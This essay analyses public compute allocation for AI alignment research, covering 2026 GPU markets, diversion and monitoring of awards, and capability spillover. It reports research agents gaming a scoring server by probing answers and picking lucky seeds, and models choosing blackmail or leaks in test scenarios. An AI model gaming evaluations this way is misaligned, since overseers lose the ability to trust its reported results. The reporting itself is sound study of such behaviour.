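Small grants from the US National Science Foundation for computer science have typically been worth up to $600,000 over three years, or about $200,000 a year. Most of that pays for people. A group with such a grant could easily pay for the interpretability study, and could pay for the flattery study by giving up a few conference trips or a piece of equipment. Training the two models would use at least a year's worth of the grant. Charitable funds for AI safety often give individual researchers tens of thousands of dollars, enough for either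 of the smaller projects but not for training the models.

A committee that refuses the first two projects is therefore unlikely to stop them if the applicants have even a small grant. The applicants may not even wait for the committee's decision, since a NAIRR award can take more than three months and a team with a few thousand dollars can usually rent eight GPUs much sooner.

### The automated-research demonstration of April 2026

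A team can also pay for AI agents that do part of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which agents designed and ran their own alignment experiments for about $18,000 (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

They chose weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion, and both were from the public Qwen family. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The student had to learn this from the teacher's answers, many of which were wrong, without seeing the correct ones.

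Wen and colleagues measured success as the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. In a made-up example where the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with a PGR of 0.23 would score 64.6% and one with 0.97 would score 79.4%.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the problem for five days, or about 800 hours in total. Each had its own computing environment and started with a different, loosely described direction. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code and trained models, with no fixed sequence of steps. They posted their findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code. A remote server held the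 correct answers and returned a score for each set of predictions. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

Many of the ideas were fairly simple. In one, the agent checked how well each of the teacher's labels fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples internally, then trained the student only on the best-fitting half. This alone reached 0.75. A second team of nine agents, given no starting directions, made slower progress and soon concentrated on a few approaches.

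The comparison between 0.97 and 0.23 makes the agents look somewhat better than they were. They had the researchers' code to start from and far more working hours, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents abused this by changing the answer to a single question and resubmitting to see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained many models that differed only in their random starting values and kept the one that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen these tricks, and they recommend checking the agents' methods on entirely new data.

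Wen and colleagues tested the agents' methods on two other datasets themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still double the human result, according to an Anthropic passage quoted in Clark's *Import AI 454* (2026). When they tried another of the methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that people had chosen the problem and the way of scoring it. The demonstration is good evidence that agents can search cheaply for solutions when a computer can score the results, but much alignment research can't be scored that way.

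The cost matters more than the PGR for the sole-supply premise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the $18,000 as a combined total for the agents' tokens and the training of the models. If all of it had been spent on chips at October's price of $2.74 per H100-hour, it would have rented about 6,600 hours. A group with an ordinary grant could afford this without asking a public pool for compute. However, part of the money pays for the use of a model whose owner can refuse to serve a customer, though competing labs also sell access to their models.

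The same demonstration is also a reason to expect compute committees to gain power. Wen and colleagues write that a shortage of researchers, not of ideas, holds alignment research back, and they suggest running thousands of agents in parallel. At their price of $22 per agent-hour, a thousand agents would cost about $530,000 a day, nearly all of a three-year NSF grant. If agents become good at a wider range of alignment problems, a team could use far more compute than it could afford, and a committee's award would matter more than it does now.

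### Telescope time that astronomers own, buy or exchange

Astronomers sometimes have alternatives too. Webb has no equal in the infrared, partly because the atmosphere glows and absorbs light at those wavelengths. But an astronomer observing visible light from the ground may have several large telescopes to choose from, some of which belong to private institutions.

The two 10-metre telescopes of the Keck Observatory in Hawaii exist largely because of gifts from a private foundation. Caltech, the University of California, the University of Hawaii and NASA share most of the observing time. Carnegie Science, a private research institution, operates the two Magellan telescopes in Chile with a group of universities. An astronomer at one of these institutions who fails to get time on a public telescope can apply to the institution's own committee, which has far fewer applicants. This is something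 like buying time elsewhere, except that access depends on the astronomer's employer.

Observatories also exchange nights. Keck has traded time with Subaru, the Japanese national telescope on the same mountain, so that astronomers on each side can use instruments their own telescope lacks. A university without a large telescope can pay for a share of someone else's, as Yale did at Keck through an agreement with Caltech.

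Private money can give a whole field access to telescopes, as it did in the search for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations. The US Congress ended NASA's programme in 1993, and donors paid for some of the work to continue. In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million over ten years to Breakthrough Listen, which bought thousands of hours on two large radio telescopes, Green Bank in West Virginia and Parkes in Australia. Astronomers who wanted to search for such signals no longer had to persuade a committee that this was a better use of the telescope than studying pulsars. Green Bank sold the time partly because its public funding was in doubt and it needed the income.

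Private donors can also pay for new telescopes. In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, announced plans for Lazuli, a space telescope with a larger mirror than Hubble's.

Services such as iTelescope rent out small telescopes by the hour over the internet, mostly to amateurs.

Astronomy also has an outside supply of telescope time, but it is slow and limited compared with the market for compute. A university usually buys into a large telescope for years at a time, then sets up its own committee to divide the nights. With $10,000, an alignment researcher can run the flattery study, while an astronomer whose proposal was rejected can do very little at Keck. In both markets, small quantities are easy to buy and the largest instruments are not.

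### Buyers whom the market serves badly

A team can't rent GPUs at the advertised price if the seller has none left. The monthly H100 price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists on-demand rentals as sold out in February, March and April 2026. Fixed-term contracts also became more expensive, with the middle half of prices rising from $1.50–$2.05 an hour in January to $2.10–$2.70 in April. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis blamed the shortage on the popularity of Anthropic's Claude and of open models, and on AI companies that had just raised money and wanted GPUs.

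The firm's overall H100 index barely moved over those months, from $2.82 in January to $2.80 in March. A team that read only the index would have thought chips were as easy to rent as before.

Contracts don't suit every buyer. SemiAnalysis assumes the customer pays 25% in advance when it quotes prices for terms of three months or more. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rising rents pushed growing firms in India into three-year contracts. A university group that needs eight GPUs for twelve days, the equivalent of the flattery study, has no use for a three-year contract and may not be allowed to sign one.

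#### Prices in 2026

GPU rental prices rose for much of 2026 and then began to fall. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which put the increase since January at 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. After those increases, a team that had fixed its budget in January could afford only 74% of the H100-hours it had planned, or 38% of the H200-hours. Grants are often written a year or more before researchers spend the money, so a rise like this can leave a team needing a committee's help with a project it could otherwise have paid for itself.

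Renting a B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to the Liquid Compute index that The Business Times cites. The price then fell to $7.19 within a few weeks. The head of Liquid Compute attributed the fall to new American export rules. Data centres in Asia that had expected to rent chips to Chinese companies were left with spare capacity and offered it to American customers.

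Other reports from November support this. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* describes start-ups that had rented more servers than they could use and were quietly looking for someone to take over the excess. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays further reporting by The Information, in which an executive at one company said that rents on some multi-year contracts for advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40% in a few weeks. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of those present wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. These are scattered reports from a market in which most contracts are private, but they suggest that a researcher with cash could get compute much more easily in November than in March.

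Researchers who only question a commercial model pay by the token rather than renting GPUs. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during the year, and Mint describes token prices as falling. It therefore became cheaper to test whether existing chatbots flatter their users, even as it became more expensive to train a model that flatters. Lower token prices don't help interpretability researchers, who need the model's internal calculations, which companies rarely sell.

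#### Large connected clusters

The price per GPU-hour also doesn't show differences in what the customer gets. The four copies in the flattery study can train on four separate machines with eight GPUs each, even in different cities. Training one large model is harder to divide. Hundreds or thousands of GPUs each process part of the data, and they must combine their results after every step before any can continue. If the network between them is slow, the GPUs are idle much of the time.

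Clusters with fast networks are a separate market. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reports that contract prices for two of Nvidia's newest products fell by 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that prices had fallen only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and for work that doesn't need a fast network, and that large, well-connected clusters had become considerably more expensive. His company SpaceX rents out such clusters, so he has an interest in this claim. His explanation is still plausible, because companies that train frontier models compete for large clusters and usually reserve them well in advance.

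Few alignment researchers outside those companies need 5,000 GPUs. Each of the two 7-billion-weight models would train in about five days on 256 GPUs. Customers can't normally expect to rent even that many on demand, so the team would probably have to reserve the cluster and pay part of the price in advance.

#### What academics have

Surveys of academics show more directly who can buy compute. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions about the GPUs they could use. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. Some waited days to use a shared machine, especially before conference deadlines.

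These percentages are rough because the sample was small and self-selected. They are also two years old, and many universities have bought newer chips since. But they suggest that many academics don't solve their shortage by renting, even at prices that look low next to a research grant. A doctoral student may have no budget of her own, and a grant with money left for salaries may have none for cloud services.

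Khandelwal and colleagues also found that academics can do more with their GPUs than they may think. The developers of Pythia-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that, with more efficient settings, four GPUs could do the same in 18 days, using 72 GPU-days instead of 192. If a committee refuses a team compute, the team may therefore be able to run its project slowly on the GPUs it already has, rather than buy compute or give up.

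An older survey casts doubt on whether compute was the main obstacle. In *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023), Musser, Gelles and colleagues asked more than 400 AI researchers in universities and industry about their needs. More said they would use a larger budget to hire people than to buy compute. The survey predates most of the boom in large language models and covered researchers in all kinds of AI, so alignment researchers today might answer differently. The results are, however, consistent with what Wen and colleagues wrote about alignment in 2026. If a project lacks people, granting or refusing it GPU-hours won't determine whether it goes ahead.

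### Which projects a refusal still stops

Whether a committee's decision determines if a project goes ahead depends on how much compute the project needs and who is asking. For projects under about $10,000, which include the interpretability study and, at most sellers' prices, the flattery study, a refusal mainly affects people with no research budget: students, researchers between grants, and academics in countries where the same sum is a large part of a year's funding. For these applicants, additionality is close to 1. A committee that wanted to use its influence on small projects well would give them priority over established groups.

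Few university groups can pay for a project that costs between roughly $50,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars without a grant written for it. The two models trained from scratch fall in this range, as would a longer experiment with research agents. If a public pool turns down such a project, the team will probably put it off until it finds a funder or shrink it, for example by training models with one billion weights. But a small model may not show the behaviour that the team wants to study. A compute committee therefore comes closest to the power of a telescope committee with projects of this size. It also has enough compute to support them. The 456 H100s of DeltaAI, one of the machines available through NAIRR, could train both models in a little over five days if they did nothing else.

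Neither the applicant nor the committee can supply the compute for much larger projects. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, takes about 4.4 million H100-hours by the same rule of thumb. This would cost $12 million at $2.74 an hour, or occupy all of DeltaAI for 400 days. The alignment researchers who can run experiments of this size mostly work at companies that own or lease the clusters, and they never apply to a public pool.

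The same limits apply to capability research in universities. A computer-science group that wants $200,000 worth of compute to train a better coding model has no more money than an alignment group, and a refusal would probably stop or shrink its project too. NAIRR also accepts start-ups with federal grants, but one that has raised a few million dollars from investors can rent the same compute within weeks, except in months like March 2026, when there was little to rent. Moving a pool's compute away from capability research will therefore mostly affect academics, whose projects are small, and will affect companies very little.

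## Whether granted compute is used as approved

Even when a project can't go ahead without a committee's compute, the committee relies on the team to carry out the approved project. The argument's third premise is that teams do so. Diversion means spending granted compute on something else.

Suppose the flattery team wins its 2,304 GPU-hours, trains three of its four copies, and uses the remaining 576 hours to train a coding model for a friend's start-up. It has diverted a quarter of the award, so use as approved (u) is 0.75. Now suppose it trains all four copies and finds a training method that also makes chatbots better at their tasks. The work may advance capabilities, but the team has diverted nothing, and closer monitoring would not have changed the result. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the same distinction in an economic model of how a lab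 divides its compute. In the model, safety work can advance capability even when a regulator observes the division correctly.

Changes of plan are harder to classify. A team may learn from its first copy that its questions were badly chosen and spend its remaining hours on a better test of the same idea. Most funders would want this, so it makes sense to count only a change of purpose as diversion. Unused hours are not diversion either, because the pool can give them to someone else.

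### From approval to results

An astronomer's proposal names the targets, the instrument settings and the exposure times, so an approved programme is close to a set of instructions for the telescope. The astronomer may later analyse the data for another purpose, but the telescope time has still gone to the approved targets, and anyone can use the archived data to pursue the original question.

A compute award usually gives the team an account on a machine. The team copies over its own programs and data and submits jobs to a queue. The machine runs the jobs until the award is used up, whether or not they belong to the approved project.

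| Step | Webb | A NAIRR award on a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| What the application specifies | Targets, instrument settings, exposure times | An aim, a method and an estimate of GPU-hours |
| Who writes the final instructions | The team, with checks by observatory staff | The team |
| Who carries them out | The observatory | The team, through its own account |
| What the funder gets | The data | A count of hours and a few short reports |
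| What other researchers get | The data, sometimes after a delay | Whatever the team makes public |

A funder that grants cloud credits is even further from the work, because a company owns the machines and deals with the team as its customer.

### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial compute providers for *Governing Through the Cloud*, which examines what providers know about their customers' jobs. Billing records show which hardware a customer used and for how long. Providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters working, and some record how busy each chip is. They do not normally look at a customer's code, data or training settings, which their terms of service allow only with permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law requires it.

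With these records, a provider can estimate how much computation a customer did, and often what kind of job it was. Training looks different from outside than inference (running a finished model), which doesn't change the model's weights. Training changes them many thousands of times, with a burst of traffic between the chips at each step.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used an electrical probe to record GPUs running 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Using five seconds of recording, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The step that updates the weights was especially easy to recognise.

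Other signals are less useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models at low precision, so training doesn't always need more precise numbers than inference, and precision can't reliably distinguish the two. The distinction itself may become less clear as the two kinds of work grow more alike, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

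An accuracy of 95% or 97% is also less impressive when most users follow the rules. Suppose a pool runs 10,000 jobs a year, and 100 of them are training runs by users who had permission only for inference. A classifier that is right 95% of the time catches 95 of the 100, but it also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Staff then have to investigate 590 jobs, 84% of which were permitted. Heim and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they wrote that a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, checking the declarations automatically, and following up the doubtful cases.

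The descriptions that accompany jobs on university clusters are another source of information. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) searched these descriptions for keywords to sort the jobs on an academic AI cluster into training, inference and other groups. This was good enough for a study of energy use. Using the same method to check for diversion would mean relying on what users chose to write, and the word "training" can describe both safety and capability research.

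### Two jobs that look the same

An alignment group and a start-up could each use the same machine to fine-tune the same public model on the same user ratings, with the same program, on eight GPUs for three days. The alignment group would want to know whether the ratings teach the model to endorse its users' mistakes, while the start-up would want a chatbot that people will enjoy using and pay for.

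The two jobs run the same calculations, so a provider could not tell them apart by recording every calculation or by reading the code and data. Afterwards, the alignment group asks the model several thousand questions that contain wrong answers, while the start-up puts it online.

Real projects would rarely match so closely. Alignment researchers often train models on odd data, such as conversations in which the assistant deliberately deceives someone, and a reviewer who could read the data would often guess the purpose. Following a team's jobs over several months would also help, because the tests the team runs after training show what it wanted to find out. But both checks require access to code and data that providers don't normally have, and someone expert enough to interpret them.

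Gan also thinks it is harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell training from inference. Some proposals for frontier labs depend on this harder distinction. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests setting risk thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. Once the research passes a threshold, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff from the dangerous activities to safety work or new applications. Someone would have to decide which activities count as dangerous and which count as safety work or new applications. Gan notes that labs do not yet keep the accounts an auditor would need for such a rule, and that Anthropic's estimate of its safety share relies on labels from a single week.

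### Research on verification

Question 36 in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) is how anyone can be sure that researchers use the compute they receive for "intended and stated purposes". Reuel and colleagues suggest workload classification as one approach, and add that it would have to protect the privacy of the researchers and of anyone whose data the researchers use. Hospital patients, for example, have not agreed to let a supercomputer's administrators read their records. Reuel and colleagues also caution that tools for monitoring large AI developers could be used to monitor individuals doing legitimate work.

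Other recent research has mostly concerned treaties between countries and the regulation of large developers, but some of it would be useful to a public pool. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how chips could issue a receipt for each job while keeping the details private. If a cluster's receipts for a month account for all the computing it could have done, it cannot have run an undeclared job. A laboratory that runs weather simulations could then show that its chips did no AI work that month. A public pool could use the same method to show that nobody had trained a model above a certain size, but the alignment group's receipts would look the same as the start-up's.

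*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect reliable evidence about the data going into and out of a cluster, but it explicitly leaves aside which jobs a regulator should allow and how to check that a declared job complies with the rules. These methods could therefore help a pool establish what its machines did, but Reuel and colleagues also ask about purpose, and that part of their question remains open.

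### Ordinary checks and what they cost

The simplest way for funders to discourage diversion is to list forbidden uses. The National Research Platform, which shares computing resources among American researchers, makes users agree not to use them for financial gain, break the law or get around its security controls. These rules cover obvious abuse, but a researcher who was granted time for an alignment study and ran a capability experiment instead, without any financial gain, might not break any of them.

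A pool can also release an award in stages. If it gave the flattery team 576 GPU-hours at a time, enough for one copy, and reviewed the results before releasing more, a team that diverted everything could waste only a quarter of the award before the first review. But the team needs only twelve days on eight GPUs, and three reviews of two weeks each, the time NAIRR quotes for its start-up awards, would add six weeks of waiting. Staging is more practical for an award that lasts a year, because a single review in the middle adds relatively little delay.

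Progress reports take less time, and NAIRR already requires them. According to NAIRR Pilot's *Call Instructions*, the pilot first expected projects to finish within six months, with updates after one month and three months. It has since relaxed that schedule. A report of a few paragraphs can't account for every hour, but reviewers could compare it with the estimate in the application. If a team said it needed 2,304 GPU-hours for four copies, used all the hours and reported on only two copies, reviewers should ask why. The team may have had to repeat failed runs, as researchers often do. More detailed reports would answer more of these questions, but writing them would take time away from research.

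NAIRR requires teams to make their results public, which provides another check. A published paper is good evidence that the approved work took place, though it doesn't show that all the compute went into it. The requirement is a particular problem for safety research because some results, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish in full. A team with such a result may need an exception.

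The strongest ordinary check is for the provider to keep control of the machine and offer only certain operations. A NAIRR team with access to a company's hosted chatbot can send it questions, but cannot use that access to mine cryptocurrency. Reuel and colleagues point to similar services for sensitive data, such as OpenSAFELY, a platform that lets academics analyse patient records without seeing the raw data and makes their use of the platform visible to others. Reuel and colleagues also cite a proposal by Trask and colleagues in which outsiders submit queries about an AI system and the host runs only those it has approved, much as an observatory does with requests for observations.

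The disadvantage is that someone has to build each operation before a researcher can use it. An observatory can offer a fixed list of instrument settings because astronomers agree on most of what they need. Alignment researchers often want to do something to a model that nobody has tried, such as changing its internal calculations halfway through an answer. If the service doesn't support the experiment, the team can't run it, even if the committee approved the proposal. The host may also see the team's idea before the team is ready to share it.

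Heim and colleagues describe a possible compromise that uses a protected area in some modern chips. A customer can run a program there and prove one fact about it, such as that it used a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. When they wrote, nobody had fully tested the method in commercial use. A pool could use such a proof to confirm that a team had trained on the data in its proposal, but the team would have to commit to that data first, and researchers often change their data as they go.

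### Reported diversion

In March 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reported that a researcher had used NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. He used more than $150,000 worth of computing to mine coins then worth $8,000 to $10,000. He said he had been testing the machines, but neither university had authorised any tests. He lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended him from awards across the federal government. The coins rose so much in value that their later sale returned almost $820,000 to NSF, according to the inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress*.

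The case shows that diversion happens, but not how often. Neither NAIRR nor any other public pool seems to have published an estimate. There also appears to be no documented case of compute awarded for safety research being used for capability research, but this is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. Bitcoin mining stands out once someone looks, because it has no place in most research projects, whereas a funder that sees only hours and short reports could easily miss an unapproved experiment on a language model.

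In the invented case from earlier, half of a pool of 100 units moves to safety and teams use 90% of their compute as approved. Each further drop of ten percentage points in that share reduces safety research's gain by 3 units and adds 2.1 units to capability research. If teams used only 70% as approved, safety research would gain 21 units instead of 27, and capability research would gain 5.3 instead of 1.1. The 5.3 figure is probably too high, because the accounting assumes that all diverted compute goes into capability research, when some might go to uses like bitcoin mining that don't advance it.

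In the same case, eliminating diversion would add 3 units of safety compute, whereas giving the awards only to teams with no other source of compute would add 18. A pool with limited staff would therefore do better to check what compute applicants already have than to monitor the jobs they run.

### Whether reputation is enough

Academics may not need much monitoring. NAIRR's public list of awards includes each project's abstract, so colleagues can see what a team promised and ask what came of it. Reviewers also consider the team's experience when a researcher applies for another award.

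Suppose a researcher expects to win five more awards, each worth about $8,000, roughly the cost of the flattery study. Diverting 500 GPU-hours would save her $1,765 at the median advertised price of $3.53. If she would lose all five awards when caught, she should expect to lose more than she saves whenever the chance of discovery is above about 4%. The real penalty could be much larger, as it was for the bitcoin miner. She can also apply openly for compute for the other project, since NAIRR accepts most kinds of AI research. If the pool were reserved for safety, she couldn't do that for a capability project, so she would be more tempted to divert compute to it.

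This argument is fairly convincing when applied to an established professor who might divert compute to something unrelated. It is weaker for a doctoral student about to leave for industry, or for a start-up that expects to buy its own compute within a year. It also depends on some chance that the diversion will be discovered, which may be very small if the unapproved work resembles the approved work.

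Reputation also works only if reviewers know who is applying. Webb's reviewers can grade anonymous proposals partly because the observatory carries out the observations itself, whoever wins. If a compute pool used anonymous review, its staff would need to check each applicant's record separately, or the pool would lose one of its easiest protections against diversion.

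## Alignment research can advance capabilities

A team that uses every GPU-hour as approved may still speed up work that its funder hoped to slow. If the flattery team finds a training method that also makes chatbots more useful, a company that wants a better coding assistant can copy the method from the team's paper. This would contradict the argument's fourth premise, that the work serves only its stated aim.

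Alignment research can cause capability spillover, the k in the earlier accounting, in three ways. A method may itself make models more useful, a finding may help someone design a better model, or other people may reuse a project's code, data or models.

### A method that made models more useful

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train AI systems towards goals that nobody could write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a model to predict the answers, and trained the robot to get high scores from it. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

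OpenAI later applied the method to language models. For InstructGPT, in 2022, contractors wrote example answers and ranked the system's attempts. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and OpenAI's competitors adopted the method for their own chatbots.

The size of this spillover depends on what counts as capability. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reports that the extra training of the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. If capability means giving users answers they prefer, this kind of training helped more than making the model 100 times larger, and k was well above 1. But early versions did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading and translation, so by that measure k was negative.

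### A finding that informed model design

Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) came out of interpretability research. It describes small components that search a text for an earlier occurrence of the current token, then predict whatever followed it.

Later that year a group at Stanford was looking for a replacement for attention, the part of most language models that compares each token with all the earlier ones. Attention takes a lot of compute on long texts, but the alternatives that took less were worse at language. The group turned the behaviour of induction heads into a simple test, found that existing alternatives did badly on it, and designed a new layer, H3, that could pass. One of H3's designers then helped build Mamba, a faster successor, and used the induction test again. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs put Mamba layers into its commercial Jamba models.

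The Stanford group used an older memory test as well as the interpretability finding, and might have found the same weakness without Anthropic's paper.

### Code that other people reused

In 2019 OpenAI published the code its researchers had used to train GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences. The developer Leandro von Werra based TRL, a free software library, on that code's design. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, now maintains TRL. When the company set out in January 2025 to reproduce DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through math and programming problems, it used TRL for the training.

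By then the library had grown far beyond OpenAI's program, so the 2019 research isn't responsible for everything people have done with the library. Data can spread the same way. Meta's training data for Llama 2, a model it released for commercial use in 2023, included comparisons that Anthropic had collected for research on helpful and harmless assistants.

### Dual uses of astronomy

A telescope committee has less reason to worry about such side effects, because an hour on Webb produces data about the sky, not a better telescope. Astronomy does have military uses, though, and the most likely exceptions are optics and asteroid tracking.

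Air turbulence blurs the view from the ground. Adaptive optics corrects this with a mirror that changes shape hundreds of times a second. The US military developed much of the technology to photograph satellites and to focus lasers through the atmosphere. It also worked in secret on using a laser to create an artificial star in the sky, which the system uses to measure the turbulence. French astronomers proposed the same idea openly in 1985, and the military declassified its work in 1991. Large observatories now depend on the technology. NASA also got the main mirror of its Roman telescope from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

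The technology in these cases consisted of instruments, and it mostly moved from the military to astronomy. People who build an instrument may well advance military optics, but a committee that allocates nights on the finished telescope has little influence over whether that happens. If Webb's committee had rejected every proposal, people would still know as much about making mirrors as they do now.

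Asteroid tracking is a harder case because the observations can be sensitive. A telescope that photographs the whole sky in search of moving objects also photographs satellites. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile holds back its full images for 80 hours to protect the positions of classified American spacecraft. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out in 1994 that a country that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Accurate orbit data would help a country do either, but only if it already had a spacecraft able to move the asteroid.

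The contrast holds for nearly all the observations a committee approves and fails mainly for the instruments. Compute has no similar division between observations and instruments, because the GPU-hours a committee grants may produce the new training method itself, which anyone with chips can use as soon as the team publishes.

### What the "Safetywashing" study measured

There seems to be no published estimate of k. The best-known related evidence is in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models.

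Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score, the weighted sum that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, −100% means it is reversed, and zero means the rankings are unrelated. They also compared each safety ranking with a ranking by the amount of compute used in training.

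| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
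| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour on every benchmark in the table. The table includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do. For comparison, Ren and colleagues report an 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. They counted correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability.

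When scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a company can present a more capable model as a safer one, which is called safetywashing. For example, it can raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. It can't reduce flattery this way, because the more capable models in the sample flattered more, so by this test the flattery team has chosen a good subject.

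A proposal to improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, could be almost pure capability research or almost none, depending on how calibration is measured. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score also rewards a model for being right, so it mixes calibration with accuracy.

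These figures describe whether more capable models score better on safety tests. Spillover is whether safety research makes models more capable, so the figures are not estimates of k. The two are related, because a team judged by a benchmark that rises with capability may end up doing capability research. But a low correlation doesn't rule out spillover, since a new way to reduce flattery, for example, could help with many other kinds of training.

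Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing research. That goes well beyond their data, which show mainly that many benchmarks don't isolate what the theorists care about.

### Later studies of safety scores

Their models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are now more than two years old. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 as agents that use tools and carry out tasks. They measured capability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, one of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had examined as a safety test.

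The knowledge score had a correlation of 0.60 (where 1 means perfect agreement) with success at customer-service tasks for a shop. Its relation to safety was less clear. In fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak secrets, the more knowledgeable models behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the sample from 21 models to 40, this correlation weakened to −0.16, and the correlation with resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance.

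Models with similar knowledge could behave very differently. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues still found sizeable differences in safety between developers. How a company trains its models probably explains part of these differences, although the study can't show it.

The choice of measure mattered again. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides which were unsafe. The balanced accuracy of these decisions had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records correctly identified had a correlation of only 0.16. Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a strong trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18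 models.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, found that more capable models generally planned long tasks more safely, especially among commercial models. The comparison excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task. Even so, the open models acted on unchecked assumptions and gave in to users who steered them towards harm.

The newer results don't overturn the older ones, but they suggest that "around half" may apply only to the benchmarks and models tested in 2024. A committee couldn't use that figure to predict the spillover from a 2026 application.

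### Tools for automating research

Spillover may be larger when a project builds tools for doing research. Very little in Anthropic's April 2026 demonstration of automated research depended on the subject being alignment. If someone scored the agents by how many programming problems their models solved, they could search for ways to train models that program better.

They were looking for ways to train a model well on another model's faulty answers. This is close to capability research, because a company with a lot of cheap, unreliable data would like to do the same. The practical benefit may be small, since the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was inconclusive.

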